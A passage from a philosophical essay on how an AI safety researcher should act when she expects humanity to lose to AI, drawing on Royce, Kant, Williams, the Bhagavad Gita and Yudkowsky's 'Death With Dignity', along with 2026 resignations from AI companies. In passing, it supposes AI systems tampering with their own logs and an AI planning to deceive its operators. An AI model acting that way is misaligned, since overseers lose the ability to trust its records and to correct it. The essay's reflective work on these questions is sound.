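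Royce explains how defeat can strengthen loyalty. Once a cause is lost, its followers see that nothing they can do at present will be enough, so they start to plan for a distant future and work harder. In their grief they feel what is missing, and they imagine what they might build. To stay loyal, they have to control both grief and imagination by picturing things they can turn into deeds. Defeat can also reveal that what someone took for loyalty was only a burst of optimism, and Royce says that anyone who doesn't find the cause dearer for her grief has "yet to learn what loyalty is".

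This is an important addition to Hill and Adams, because people who keep standing for a lost cause may also preserve it for others who will have better luck. Poland became independent again ten years after Royce's book came out.

The researcher can use only part of Royce's account, since Poland could come back only because there were still Poles. If AI kills everyone, no later generation will take up her work. The account is more useful for the smaller defeats along the way. If a legislature votes down a safety bill she has worked on for three years, the people who remember what was in it can reintroduce it after the next election.

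Royce's advice to idealize the cause is also dangerous. He admits that memory makes the past seem more glamorous and that grieving people are fond of myths, though he thinks myths are often truer than history. After the American Civil War, supporters of the defeated Confederacy did much of what he describes. Grief and imagination made a terrible cause dearer to them, and they spread a myth that their side had been just and heroic and had not fought mainly to keep slavery.

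Royce does have a test for causes, which he calls loyalty to loyalty. Roughly, a good cause has to support other people's loyalties as well as one's own, and slavery fails this test badly. He also concedes that a loyal man's belief in his cause may be unfounded, and the good he finds in serving it may then be an illusion. So if AI safety becomes dearer to the researcher with every setback, she learns something about herself but not whether her project is any good.

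### The man who knows it can't be done

Confucius spent years travelling between the states of a divided China, looking for a ruler who would put his ideas into practice. In *Analects* 14.38, part of the collection of his sayings and conversations, his disciple Zilu spends a night at Stone Gate. When the gatekeeper asks where he has come from, Zilu names the house of Kong, Confucius's family name. In the translation given in *The Unyielding Spirit*, the gatekeeper then asks whether Kong is the man who "knows it cannot be done, yet persists in doing it".

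The conversation ends there, so readers have to decide what the gatekeeper meant. Many take his remark as a compliment. According to the note to an online translation of *The Analects*, Confucius's attitude was a conscious moral commitment rather than blind stubbornness, and he fully understood that his hopes of restoring good government and the old rituals were almost certain to fail. But the gatekeeper could just as well have been making fun of him. In the next passage, a passerby hears Confucius playing the stone chimes and tells him, in effect, to give up if nobody appreciates him.

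The notes on that passage in *The Analects* compare it with 18.6, where Zilu asks two farmers the way to a river crossing. The farmers have withdrawn from public life and think he should too. When Confucius hears this, he sighs that he can't live with birds and beasts, and says he wouldn't be trying to change the world if it were following the Way. He thinks he is needed because the world is in a bad state, which the farmers treat as a reason to leave it alone.

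The twelfth-century commentator Zhu Xi included another interpretation in his edition, in which the gatekeeper was mocking Confucius but had misunderstood him, since a sage never thinks that the world is beyond help. If so, Confucius didn't know that it couldn't be done. Like the researcher, he was working for something unlikely, and we don't need a symbolic reason to explain why he went on. But passage 18.7 supports the gatekeeper's description. There Zilu says that a gentleman takes office to do what is right, and already knows that the Way will not prevail.

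Whichever reading is correct, Confucius did much more than make a gesture. He went on teaching, and within four centuries of his death Chinese emperors had made his teaching official doctrine. But we know about the gatekeeper's remark only because Confucius's students survived him and wrote things down. There must have been many stubborn teachers whom everybody forgot, so his example doesn't show that people who persist are right in the end.

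### When the act is really about oneself

Some of Hill's critics suspect that the protester cares mainly about her own purity. Williams examines this suspicion through cases in which refusing to act clearly makes the outcome worse. In one, a man refuses an invitation to kill another man, despite being told that someone else will then shoot that man and several more. They all die. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's welfare, accuses him of protecting his own moral purity and letting others suffer for it. Williams calls this the charge of moral self-indulgence.

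The charge of moral self-indulgence has to mean more than that someone had moral reasons for doing something with a worse result. Otherwise, the utilitarian who makes it would only be repeating that he disagrees. Someone who dies bravely doing what he takes to be his duty, in a project that does more harm than good, may be rash or foolish without being self-indulgent. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams imagines a man who deserts someone who depends on him, supposedly for the general welfare, but really cares about his picture of himself as a virtuous utilitarian.

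Williams defines self-indulgence by what a person is concerned with. He contrasts a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan, Isolde's lover in medieval romance. Similarly, a generous person thinks about what somebody needs and is pleased by how things will turn out for them, while a self-indulgent person thinks about expressing his own generosity and is pleased to have done so. Williams finds it odd to deliberate by asking what a generous person would do, but doing so isn't self-indulgent, because the person asking isn't admiring himself.

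This is why Williams denies that acts of integrity are self-indulgent in general. He thinks integrity isn't a motive. People show it when they act from the motives that are most deeply their own, and those motives are about things other than integrity. If the researcher refuses to sign because someone might rely on the statement and get hurt, she is thinking about that person. She needn't be thinking about her integrity, even if other people see it in what she does. If she acted for the sake of her integrity, she would have only herself to think about.

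She might explain her refusal by saying that even if somebody is going to deceive the public, it won't be her. Williams also considers this thought, which he calls "not through me". He says that although it mentions the speaker, it doesn't express any particular motive. One person may say it because she is afraid that the act would contaminate her, another because she is too proud to let anyone push her into things, and a third because she cares about the people who would be deceived.

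Williams warns that it is hard to tell which motive anyone is acting on, including oneself. He gives some weight to whether the person makes a sacrifice, because someone who does can still admire her own virtue but has less opportunity to. This counts in favor of Adams's martyrs, but it isn't conclusive, since some people enjoy being martyrs.

Williams also says that misdirected concern changes what people do, which suggests a more practical check. The researcher could imagine hearing on Thursday evening that the engineers have fixed both failures and repeated the tests, so the statement is now true. If she would be relieved, she was worried about the system. If she would be a little disappointed that she could no longer send the resignation letter she had drafted, she was probably playing Tristan. She could also ask whether she would let a more influential colleague make the objection and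 get all the credit.

### Yudkowsky on staying sane

In December 2025, Yudkowsky gave similar advice about private distress in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a post explaining three methods for staying sane. When journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he often answers that he dislikes drama and remembers that "it's not about me".

The oldest reason comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad as the world ends is a familiar trope, and Yudkowsky finds such a character too predictable to write or to be. An intelligent character wouldn't make his own distress worse and then behave badly because of it.

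Yudkowsky's second method is to remember that the story isn't about him. He describes someone who, years before modern AI, believed he was about to build an artificial general intelligence. After meeting Yudkowsky, this person began to agonize over having almost destroyed the world. This person had never come close to doing so, but Yudkowsky rolled his eyes at how he had again made himself the subject of the story. Yudkowsky spent his teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He says he reviewed his mistakes and changed his policies, but made no great show of regret, because he had work to do on the problem.

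Finally, he decides to stay sane. He thinks that the mind holds images of what one is about to do, which feel like predictions but work as plans. He occasionally gets out of bed by replacing the image of himself staying there with one of himself getting up. He doesn't tell himself that he will fall apart when the news gets worse, because a person who thinks of breakdown as the normal reaction may then act that way. He insists that this doesn't involve lying to himself about what is likely. He also doesn't claim that it works on everything, and says that someone whose brain is short of a neurotransmitter will probably do better with medication than with clearer thinking.

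The second method is very close to Williams's view. The first is less close, because a man who refuses to be a cliché is thinking about what sort of character he is, and Yudkowsky says that going insane would be beneath his dignity. But Williams allows that some virtues, perhaps including courage, may be easier to act on if a person thinks about having them. The first method seems harmless if Yudkowsky uses it to stay steady and not to choose his projects.

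Yudkowsky expects that almost nobody can reproduce his methods, and he tells readers who can't to find their own. He calls sanity a skill to give them hope of learning it, and adds that they needn't feel bad if they haven't. The comments on his post are mixed in the way he predicted. One reader saw no difficulty in copying all three methods. Another, who was anxious about everyone dying, found nothing in the post that directly helped. This reader had once slept badly until a girlfriend suggested that it might be a mistake to spend bedtime reading *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival.

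A more serious objection in the comments is that the post tells people only what not to do. The post seems to assume that going crazy means doing things one would normally recognize as crazy. But the end of the world is so unlike anything people have prepared for that they may no longer know what a sane response would be. Someone who found meaning in the hope of leaving a mark on the world, for example, won't know what to do if the world is about to end. One commenter proposed a "base plan" of staying still and dying quietly, which would be better than going crazy and which people could replace as soon as they thought of something better. Another answered that sanity requires much more than that, since it means taking in the new situation and acting sensibly in it, and people can fail at that without doing anything dramatic.

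This objection seems right. If the researcher stops thinking about her own role in the catastrophe, she can give the problem more attention, but she still has to work out what to do about it. Doing nothing is a poor plan if she could raise the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points.

### Refusing to sign and choosing what to work on

She has good symbolic reasons for refusing on Friday. Refusing would keep her name off a false statement and leave nobody else worse off, because the manager will sign it anyway. She can also bear witness by keeping a dated record of the two failed tests in case of an inquiry, even if she doesn't expect one. When friends ask whether the system is safe, she can say plainly that she doesn't think so, without softening her answer to spare them or exaggerating it to move them.

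Acts like these usually take little away from her other work, but she should still check. If her career saves 800,000 lives in expectation, as on the earlier figures, and lasts 80,000 working hours, she saves ten lives per hour on average. Taking two hours from her audit for a vigil outside the company's offices would mean saving twenty fewer lives in expectation, but she could avoid that loss by going in the evening instead of watching television.

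Refusing is harder to justify when it would harm other people. Suppose the company would fire her for not signing and give her job to someone careless, lowering humanity's chance of survival by 0.002 percentage points, an expected loss of 160,000 lives. Wanting to dissociate herself from the statement then looks like a weak reason to refuse. If she should still refuse, it must be for a weightier reason, such as a duty not to deceive people who will rely on her word.

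Symbolic reasons help least with choosing between research projects. Suppose she could spend five years studying how an AI might come to care about human beings, which seems to her the kind of work a decent civilization would be doing at the end. She thinks this would raise the chance of survival by 0.002 percentage points. Or she could build a dull tool that detects when AI systems have tampered with their own logs, which would raise it by 0.008 percentage points, a difference worth 480,000 lives.

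Both projects already put her on humanity's side, so choosing the first because it expresses her values more clearly would be as vain as preferring the brave protest to the tedious audit. Yudkowsky's talk of humanity's tombstone in "Death With Dignity" doesn't support that choice either, because he measures dignity there by the odds of survival.

If she had no idea which project would help more, she could reasonably pick the one that meant more to her. She might also work better on it, which would be a good reason to prefer it. But on these numbers, she would have to work four times as well for it to help as much.

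## Duties that do not depend on likely success

If the researcher refuses to sign the false safety statement even when refusing would probably lead to deaths, she needs a stronger reason than wanting to stand for honesty. She could say she has a duty not to deceive people who will rely on her word. People often think that duties hold when the odds are poor, as when a lifeguard has to go after swimmers in heavy surf even though most of them drown anyway. But nobody thinks he should swim out to a boat that sank last week, when there is no one left to save. Since a duty stops holding at some point as the odds worsen, she needs to know which of hers would still hold at a 99% chance of failure.

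### A good will that achieves nothing

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argues that a good will is good because of how a person wills, whatever comes of it. In the translation in Lumen Learning's *First Section*, he imagines someone whom "a step-motherly nature" has left unable to carry out her purpose. Even if she tried her hardest and achieved nothing, her good will would still shine by itself "like a jewel". Kant compares usefulness to the jewel's setting. It makes the jewel easier to handle and attracts people who aren't experts, but experts ignore it when they value the stone.

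Kant adds that a good will involves summoning all the means in our control and is more than "a mere wish". A researcher who sincerely hopes that a system is safe but doesn't test it fails this standard, which is close to Antipater's demand that a person do everything in her power. But Kant didn't share the Stoic belief that virtue is enough for happiness. On his account, a researcher could have a thoroughly good will and still be miserable. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he criticizes the Stoics for treating the awareness of one's own virtue as if it were happiness.

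The jewel passage is about the worth of her effort, but it gives her no reason to make this particular effort. Her will would be just as good if she moved to malaria research and worked as conscientiously there. In two later works, Kant gives a reason to keep going.

### Unlikely ends

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant disagrees with the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, who thought that individuals make moral progress but that humanity as a whole only swings back and forth. Kant replies that every generation has a duty to influence the next so that people become better, and that he doesn't have to prove they will. History may give him many reasons for doubt, but unless the doubts become certain, he can't exchange a clear duty for the prudent rule that one shouldn't attempt what can't be done. He argues that past failure doesn't justify giving up even a technical aim, such as flying in balloons,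 and still less a moral one. He adds that Mendelssohn must have hoped for progress himself, since he worked hard to educate his own people.

Four years later, in the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant applies this to perpetual peace, a lasting end to war between states. He says we must work for it even if there isn't the slightest theoretical likelihood of reaching it, as long as nobody can prove it impossible. We have a duty to act as if peace could come, and to work towards whatever political arrangements seem most likely to bring it about, but he says no one can have a duty to *believe* that it will come.

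This fits the researcher well, because she can still say 1% when people ask and keep working. Kant's "as if" doesn't justify wishful planning, because she acts as if humanity could survive, which she believes anyway, and not as if her favourite project will work. Nor does it justify the reasoning Yudkowsky warned about in 2022, in which people assume that a fact that would doom their scheme is false because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. They do the same with the next unwelcome fact, and are soon making plans for a world that is nothing like the real one.

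Kant claims only that low odds of success don't remove a duty a person already has. He thought he had shown separately that reason forbids war, and a researcher trying to prevent human extinction likewise needs a separate argument that doing so is *her* duty. Kant's duty to improve later generations is an obvious place to start, since nobody can improve people who never exist. He also says in the *Doctrine of Virtue* that a duty to adopt an end leaves some latitude about how much to do for it, so she could keep humanity's survival among her aims, give it two evenings a month and work as a doctor the rest of the time.

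### What would count as proof

Kant also held that a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it, a principle philosophers summarize as "ought implies can". If the researcher can't save humanity, she has no duty to save it. But she can work toward saving it, so the principle by itself doesn't excuse her from doing so.

Kant sometimes argues from "ought" to "can". He imagines a prince who threatens to hang a man unless the man gives false evidence against someone honest. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but Kant thinks he will admit that he could, because he knows he ought to. This is fairly persuasive when the man only has to decide. It would be a bad argument about AI, because people ought to make advanced AI safe if they build it, but it doesn't follow that there is any way to do so.

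Nobody has proved human survival impossible the way mathematicians have proved some constructions impossible. For some two thousand years people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Their failures were good evidence that it couldn't be done, but Ferdinand von Lindemann didn't prove it until 1882. Yampolskiy, who put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, has argued that people can't control a superintelligent AI. Even if he proved it, humanity could still survive by not building one, so the proof would be a reason to change methods and keep working for survival.

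In practice, proof in this strict sense is too much to ask for. Rescuers looking for a hiker who vanished in the snow three weeks ago don't need such proof that he is dead before they stop. They stop when he could be alive only if they were wrong about something well established, such as how long a person can survive in that cold. That seems a better standard, and the researcher's 1% falls far short of it, because it is a guess about an unprecedented event, on which experts disagree by a factor of ten or more.

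Kant's rule, like Chrysippus's rule about health and illness, doesn't distinguish between a 10% chance of success and a 0.01% chance, so it can't settle whether someone should spend forty years on the aim.

### Action without its fruits

People often compare Kant with the Bhagavad Gita, a Sanskrit poem about two thousand years old that is part of the epic *Mahabharata*. The warrior Arjuna sees his relatives and teachers in the opposing army and refuses to fight. His charioteer, the god Krishna, tells him in verse 2.47 that he has a right to action but never to its fruits. Krishna adds that Arjuna shouldn't act for the sake of the fruits or become attached to inaction, so the verse can't be used as an excuse for stopping.

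In the Bhagavad Gita, Arjuna is horrified by the thought of winning, because he would have to kill his own family to do it. He isn't really facing a lost cause, but Krishna tells him to treat success and failure alike, so the advice also covers people who expect to fail.

Krishna tells Arjuna to do his duty without wanting rewards for himself. In *An Analysis of Consequentialism and Deontology in the Normative Ethics of the Bhagavadgītā* (2012), Sandeep Sreekumar argues that this teaching is not Kantian, though it sounds a lot like Kant. He reads Krishna as a kind of rule-consequentialist, someone who justifies rules of conduct by their results. On this reading, the rules Arjuna follows still have a purpose, because they serve liberation from the cycle of rebirth and hold the world together. The third chapter offers good support for this, since Krishna says there that the worlds would perish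 if he stopped acting. Other verses fit less easily, such as the one in which Krishna says it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well.

Either way, Arjuna's duty comes from his birth into the warrior class, while Kant's duties apply to anyone who can reason. The researcher wasn't born an auditor of AI systems, and the verse doesn't help her decide whether she should be one. If Sreekumar is right, she also can't use it to excuse not caring whether her audits are useful.

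### Rescue

The researcher might think she has a duty of rescue. In Peter Singer's 1972 example, a man passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning, and he clearly ought to wade in even though he will ruin his clothes. He should still wade in if the child has been under so long that she has only a 1% chance of survival, because ruined clothes are a small loss. If the pond were a freezing river in which he would probably drown too, hardly anyone would say he had to try. So a duty of rescue can hold even when success is very unlikely, but the worse the odds, the less he is required to sacrifice. The duty ends when the child is safe or certainly dead, or when a more capable rescuer takes over.

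On her own figures, the researcher's career gives each living person one extra chance in ten thousand of surviving. If only one person were in danger, nobody would expect her to spend forty years giving him that chance. But eight billion people are in danger, so her duty depends on whether many small claims add up to a big one. John Taurek argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that they don't, because no one suffers the combined loss. On a view like his, nobody she might help has a strong enough claim to her whole career. If the claims do add up, she has a very demanding duty, but it rests on the same 800,000 lives that a consequentialist would cite. A duty of rescue is therefore much less independent of expected value than she may have hoped.

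### A fair share

Preventing a catastrophe is a job for many people, so perhaps each person owes only a share of the work. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that when people share a duty to do good, nobody has to do more to make up for others who do less.

The size of her share depends on who else she counts. Suppose a proper effort would take 100,000 people ten years, or a million years of work. At 2,000 hours a year, that is two billion hours, so if five billion adults divided it equally, each would owe 24 minutes. If only the 200,000 people with suitable skills can do the work, each owes five years. These figures are invented, but in either case she could finish her share and stop even if the danger were as great as ever, which heroic responsibility would not allow.

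Murphy's limit seems too lenient when helping is easy. Two children are drowning and two adults are standing by. One adult walks away, and the other pulls out a child and says that he has done his half. Almost everyone thinks he should go back for the second child. The limit is more plausible when doing the other person's share would take him five more years.

Whether someone must still do their fair share when the odds are bad depends on the kind of task. If people are bailing out a leaking boat, each bucket does a little good, so a passenger should bail even if most of the others won't. If it takes ten people to lift a beam off a trapped man and only four have come, straining at it achieves nothing, and they should call for six more. Some work on AI risk is like bailing, such as fixing one flaw in one system. An international agreement to slow down AI development is more like lifting the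 beam, because it may achieve little unless every country with the necessary computers joins.

### Having helped to make the danger

Some people owe more than a bystander does. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He had been helping to make AI systems more capable, since pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he first decided just to leave, because "I thought I can't be part of this anymore", and it occurred to him only afterwards that resigning could be useful.

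A duty to stop contributing to something wrong hardly depends on success at all. Coxon could fulfil it even if someone else took over his job the next morning. Similarly, a guard who resigns from a prison where the guards beat people fulfils the duty as soon as he stops beating them, even if the prisoners are beaten as often as before. A critic could therefore be right that Coxon changed nothing, and he would still have fulfilled the duty. It applies less clearly to someone who audits systems at the same company, because she has to work out whether she is contributing to the danger or reducing it.

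She may also have a duty to make up for her earlier wrongs, which the British philosopher W. D. Ross counted among our basic duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). How much Coxon owes, if anything, depends partly on whether he had a good excuse. He told a reporter he had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow things down if that were ever necessary, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. But he stayed where he was even though a friend had argued that pretraining could be dangerous for the world and had tried to get him to move to something else.

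Suppose the researcher did similar work when she was younger and believes it lowered humanity's chance of survival by 0.002 percentage points. Her audits add 0.01 points over forty years, or 0.00025 a year, so she would need eight years of auditing to make up for it. When the cause looks hopeless, this duty to make amends weakens less than the duty to rescue does. Someone who floods his neighbour's house and can't afford to restore it must still pay what he can. But the duty is limited to the harm she did, so after those eight years she would need another reason to continue.

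### A duty to warn

People who know about a serious danger often have a duty to tell those it threatens. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, the Supreme Court of California held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which may include warning her. Warnings usually help people avoid the danger, but they can be owed for other reasons. A doctor should normally tell a patient that she is dying even if there is no treatment, because she may want to see her sister or sell the house. It is her life, and she needs to know how much of it is probably left. So a duty to warn, unlike a duty of rescue, can hold even if the danger is certain to arrive. It ends only if nobody can hear the warning or use it in any way.

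The warning has to be accurate, since the point is to let other people decide for themselves. If the researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 99% and most of her colleagues say 10%, she should mention both estimates. She also has to put the warning where people will notice it, not in the appendix of a sixty-page report. Once they understand it, she has fulfilled this duty, even if they don't care, and she needn't keep repeating it unless something changes.

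Coxon seems to have thought of his resignation partly in these terms. Hindustan Times reports that supporters and critics both called him a whistleblower, but he rejected the word because he had revealed no secrets and was only saying in public what researchers say to one another. He had written that those who build AI sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

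The details of a warning matter if it is to inform anyone. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. His resignation thread had said that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are compatible if he thinks that joining the race is irresponsible in itself, but someone who read only the thread could easily think he had watched Anthropic skip its safety checks.

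Listeners will also want to know what he stood to gain. He worked at Anthropic for four months, as Mills reports, not the three years given in the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Williams would give some weight to the sacrifice because it makes a flattering motive a little less likely, though it doesn't make the forecast any more accurate.

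More than 100 million people saw the posts, and the response surprised Coxon. Within days the heads of several rival companies said that AI development should slow down. A person who expects nobody to listen to her warning may therefore be wrong. But most resignations don't get this response. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote that "we may not survive this" and attracted much less notice. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

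Coxon doesn't claim the cause is lost. He accepts the word "doomer" if it means someone who thinks we will die unless we change what we're doing. On October 5 he told the New York City Council that the companies were being extremely reckless and that the most advanced development may need to slow down, according to news.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026).

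### When hopeless resistance hurts someone

Auditing a system or warning the public doesn't injure anyone, so either is easy to justify even if it fails. Fighting back does injure people, so it is harder to justify. The philosopher Daniel Statman, in "On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense" (2008), examines the common view that a victim may harm an attacker only if this has a reasonable chance of averting the attack, since otherwise she seems only to add to the harm. But hardly anyone can believe the implication that, because they had practically no hope of saving themselves, the Jews who rose against the Germans in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943 had no right to kill the soldiers who had come to deport them to their deaths.

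Statman's solution is that the attackers were also assaulting their victims' honour by treating them as people who counted for nothing. The victims couldn't save their lives by fighting, but they had a reasonable chance of defending their honour, so Statman can keep the success condition.

One might reply that the soldiers had forfeited any complaint by taking part in mass murder, and that the fighters didn't need to succeed. Letting people fight for honour is also dangerous. Men have killed each other in duels over very small insults, so Statman's argument needs some limit on how much harm honour can justify. But he has identified a real problem, because someone who hurts another person to prevent a disaster has to find a different reason or stop if hurting them won't prevent it.

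Suppose a campaigner wants to wreck a company's data centre and might injure the night staff, although he expects other companies to carry on. He can't call this self-defence, because it won't defend anybody. He can't justify it as a defence of his honour either, because the technician on the night shift isn't treating him as worthless. She also has as much right to her life as the people he says he is protecting. Hill's symbolic protester only speaks out, and so has far less to justify.

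### Keeping one's ethics when the plan will fail

Duties can forbid actions as well as require them, and people who expect to lose may be tempted to ignore these limits. The researcher, for example, may see no reason not to lie if everyone will soon be dead.

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued from the bad odds that people shouldn't break their ethics to try to save the world. He thinks the plans for which people propose to lie or steal won't save it, so anyone who carried them out would give up their ethics for nothing. He allows that there might be something to discuss if breaking one's ethics would really save the world.

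Most of Yudkowsky's reasons concern consequences, although the argument looks like one from duty. If good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate with one another or anyone else. If an unexpected hope appears, they will need others to believe them at once. People who propose desperate schemes also tend to dismiss objections on the ground that we're doomed otherwise, so their schemes usually do harm. Yudkowsky compares them to people who think that, as consequentialists, they should rob a bank to help the poor. Such people count the money the poor receive but forget what happens in a society where nobody can safely keep savings. He advises anyone who reasons like this to stop calculating utilities and follow their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

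His argument doesn't forbid a plan that would work, and he is fairly open about this. He describes himself as only relatively safe to be around, and says he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world. His restraint depends on his belief that no such option exists.

Suppose the researcher could forge a test result to frighten a regulator into delaying a dangerous system. She thinks this would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points if nobody finds out, and lower it by 0.03 if somebody does. She guesses that the chance of exposure is 50%. The expected effect is

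0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.01 percentage points,

as much as her whole career. But if the real chance of exposure is 75%, the effect is

0.25 × 0.05 − 0.75 × 0.03 = −0.01 percentage points,

and she has undone her career instead. The answer turns on a number that she has guessed while hoping for a particular result, so she has good reason to distrust it. This supports Yudkowsky's advice in nearly every real case. It doesn't give her a reason to be honest if she somehow knew that nobody would ever find out.

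Kant would say that an AI safety researcher must not lie even to save lives. Few people go that far, and many who believe in duties think a duty can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. That exception would permit too much in AI safety, where almost everything has some tiny chance of affecting billions of lives. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of saving eight billion people amounts to 800,000 lives in expectation, and if that were enough to permit a lie, she could justify one most weeks. So if she accepts an exception for emergencies, it should cover only acts that she has strong grounds to think will save people, such as lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Her duty not to deceive then holds in the cases she will actually meet, and she doesn't have to assume that every dishonest plan fails.

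### Staying or leaving

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, and that "for me, this means leaving", as PC Gamer reports. He planned to take a degree in poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", according to Elliott, writing for the British broadcaster LBC. His reason doesn't depend on how likely humanity is to survive, or on AI being the main danger, since he thought other things also put the world in peril. But it concerns what he could do with integrity, and a colleague with the same values might act on them best by staying.

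Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, which he believes is trying its best, although he says it isn't clearly on track to solve the problem. A philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design its model's character went further, writing publicly that no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone, and that he supports efforts to make sure none ever is. He also thought Anthropic might someday have to drop out of the race unilaterally. Both have said these things openly, so neither has abandoned the duty to warn by working there.

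In his thread, Coxon gives a less flattering account of why people stay. He wrote that people at Anthropic think none of their competitors will be responsible, so they have to build the technology first, "despite the risk". This reasoning has the form of a duty, and Kant tested such principles by asking whether you could will that everyone act on them. Suppose every company builds a dangerous technology whenever it thinks it would be more careful than the others. Since most people think well of themselves, every company will build it and cite the others as its reason.

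An employee could defend a narrower principle of taking part as long as others would go ahead anyway, and stopping if they stop. Everyone could act on this principle. But if every company is privately willing to stop and none of them admits it, they will all carry on, so people who hold the principle have to say they would stop and look for an agreement. Coxon asked researchers who remain whether they should "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions, and this principle requires them to call for different conditions. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly supported a slower pace by the time he spoke in New York.

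If the researcher stays for this reason, she should write down now, before she owns much of the company, what would make her leave, such as her company refusing an agreement that its competitors had accepted. The philosopher who joined Anthropic accepted shares, partly because he could give some of the money away. He acknowledged that the shares could bias him and said he might give them up later. One of his readers thought he should refuse them from the start, because someone who assesses whether a system is dangerous shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding that it is.

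## Measuring good action by its effect on the odds of survival

Suppose the researcher stays at her company, spends a month testing a new system, and wants to know how well she did. She can't judge her work by whether humanity survives, since she expects that it won't, and her hours are a poor guide because people can work late on something useless. In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed a score for people in her position, measured in units he called dignity points. She earns them by raising humanity's odds of survival, so she can score well even if everyone dies.

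### An announcement on April Fools' Day

Yudkowsky published the post on LessWrong on April 1 as "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and that people should help it die with slightly more dignity. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate. When the reader asks how to decide between living in a world where the post is a joke and one where it is serious, he says to work out what is true and consider nothing else.

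This left many people unsure what he meant. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, explained in a comment that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed the comment. MIRI had not adopted such a strategy, though it later changed its strategy, and it didn't tell its staff how to motivate themselves. Not all of them shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. Only five MIRI researchers had answered a survey that Bensinger ran the year before, and their estimates of the chance of things going badly wrong ranged from 66% to 98%.

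Yudkowsky also writes that doubling our chances of survival would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He can't have meant zero literally, because nobody can double zero, and he spends much of the post on how humanity might survive. Bensinger took the figure to mean that the chance was too low to estimate precisely, and that people could make a lot of progress without raising it to 10%. Bensinger would have been shocked to learn that Yudkowsky put the chance at one in a billion.

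### A goal within reach

Yudkowsky was writing for people who lose heart at such odds. He advises them not to invest all their emotion in a reward they probably won't get, and to focus on something they can have.

One of his examples is Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected this research, at best, to let somebody at an AI company give a speculative warning that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and they would go ahead because their competitors were close behind. Yudkowsky still thought this a more dignified end than one in which nobody had tried to look. He was glad for a similar reason that MIRI had worked on alignment. People couldn't know the problem was too hard for them before anyone made a serious attempt, and somebody had to try in case an attempt was enough to solve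 it.

So he judges an attempt by what people knew when they made it, and MIRI keeps its points even though it failed. He also says that anyone who helps humanity die with one more point dies with a hundred points of her own. The researcher can therefore feel that she has done very well even if she adds little to humanity's total. Since everyone's contribution is multiplied by the same hundred, the multiplier doesn't affect which project scores best.

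This is close to Sabien's idea of victory, which is to have done one's best, but Yudkowsky's standard is stricter in that four weeks of late nights earn the researcher no points unless they improved the odds. One reader of the post reminded others not to do things they believe have no chance of making the end of the world less likely, because trying alone earns no dignity. However, nobody can observe humanity's odds, so the researcher will have to estimate her own points, and she can be as generous in that estimate as in judging whether she did her best.

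### Neither acceptance nor false hope

Yudkowsky thinks that someone who fights marginally longer dies with marginally more dignity, although "death with dignity" sounds like giving up. When an imaginary reader asks whether he means accepting certain death without childish regrets, he replies "Don't be ridiculous", because accepting death wouldn't raise anyone's odds of survival. He regrets what he expects to happen to the planet and thinks it beneath his dignity to pretend otherwise. He wouldn't want extinction however certain it became, whereas Chrysippus would have wanted to be ill if he knew that fate required it.

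He is just as hard on people who assume away whatever would doom their favorite scheme. Suppose the researcher's plan needs four separate things to be true, and she gives each a 10% chance but plans as if all four were certain. If they are independent, she is planning for a world with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. Yudkowsky says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to use it exactly once, and people who reason this way don't keep count. He also thinks that the first estimate is usually much too high. In a field as untested as this one, he would give a plan that seemed certain to work, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance, and one that seemed 40% likely practically none. He has no data for these numbers, but anyone who has had a kitchen rebuilt knows which way such estimates tend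 to be wrong.

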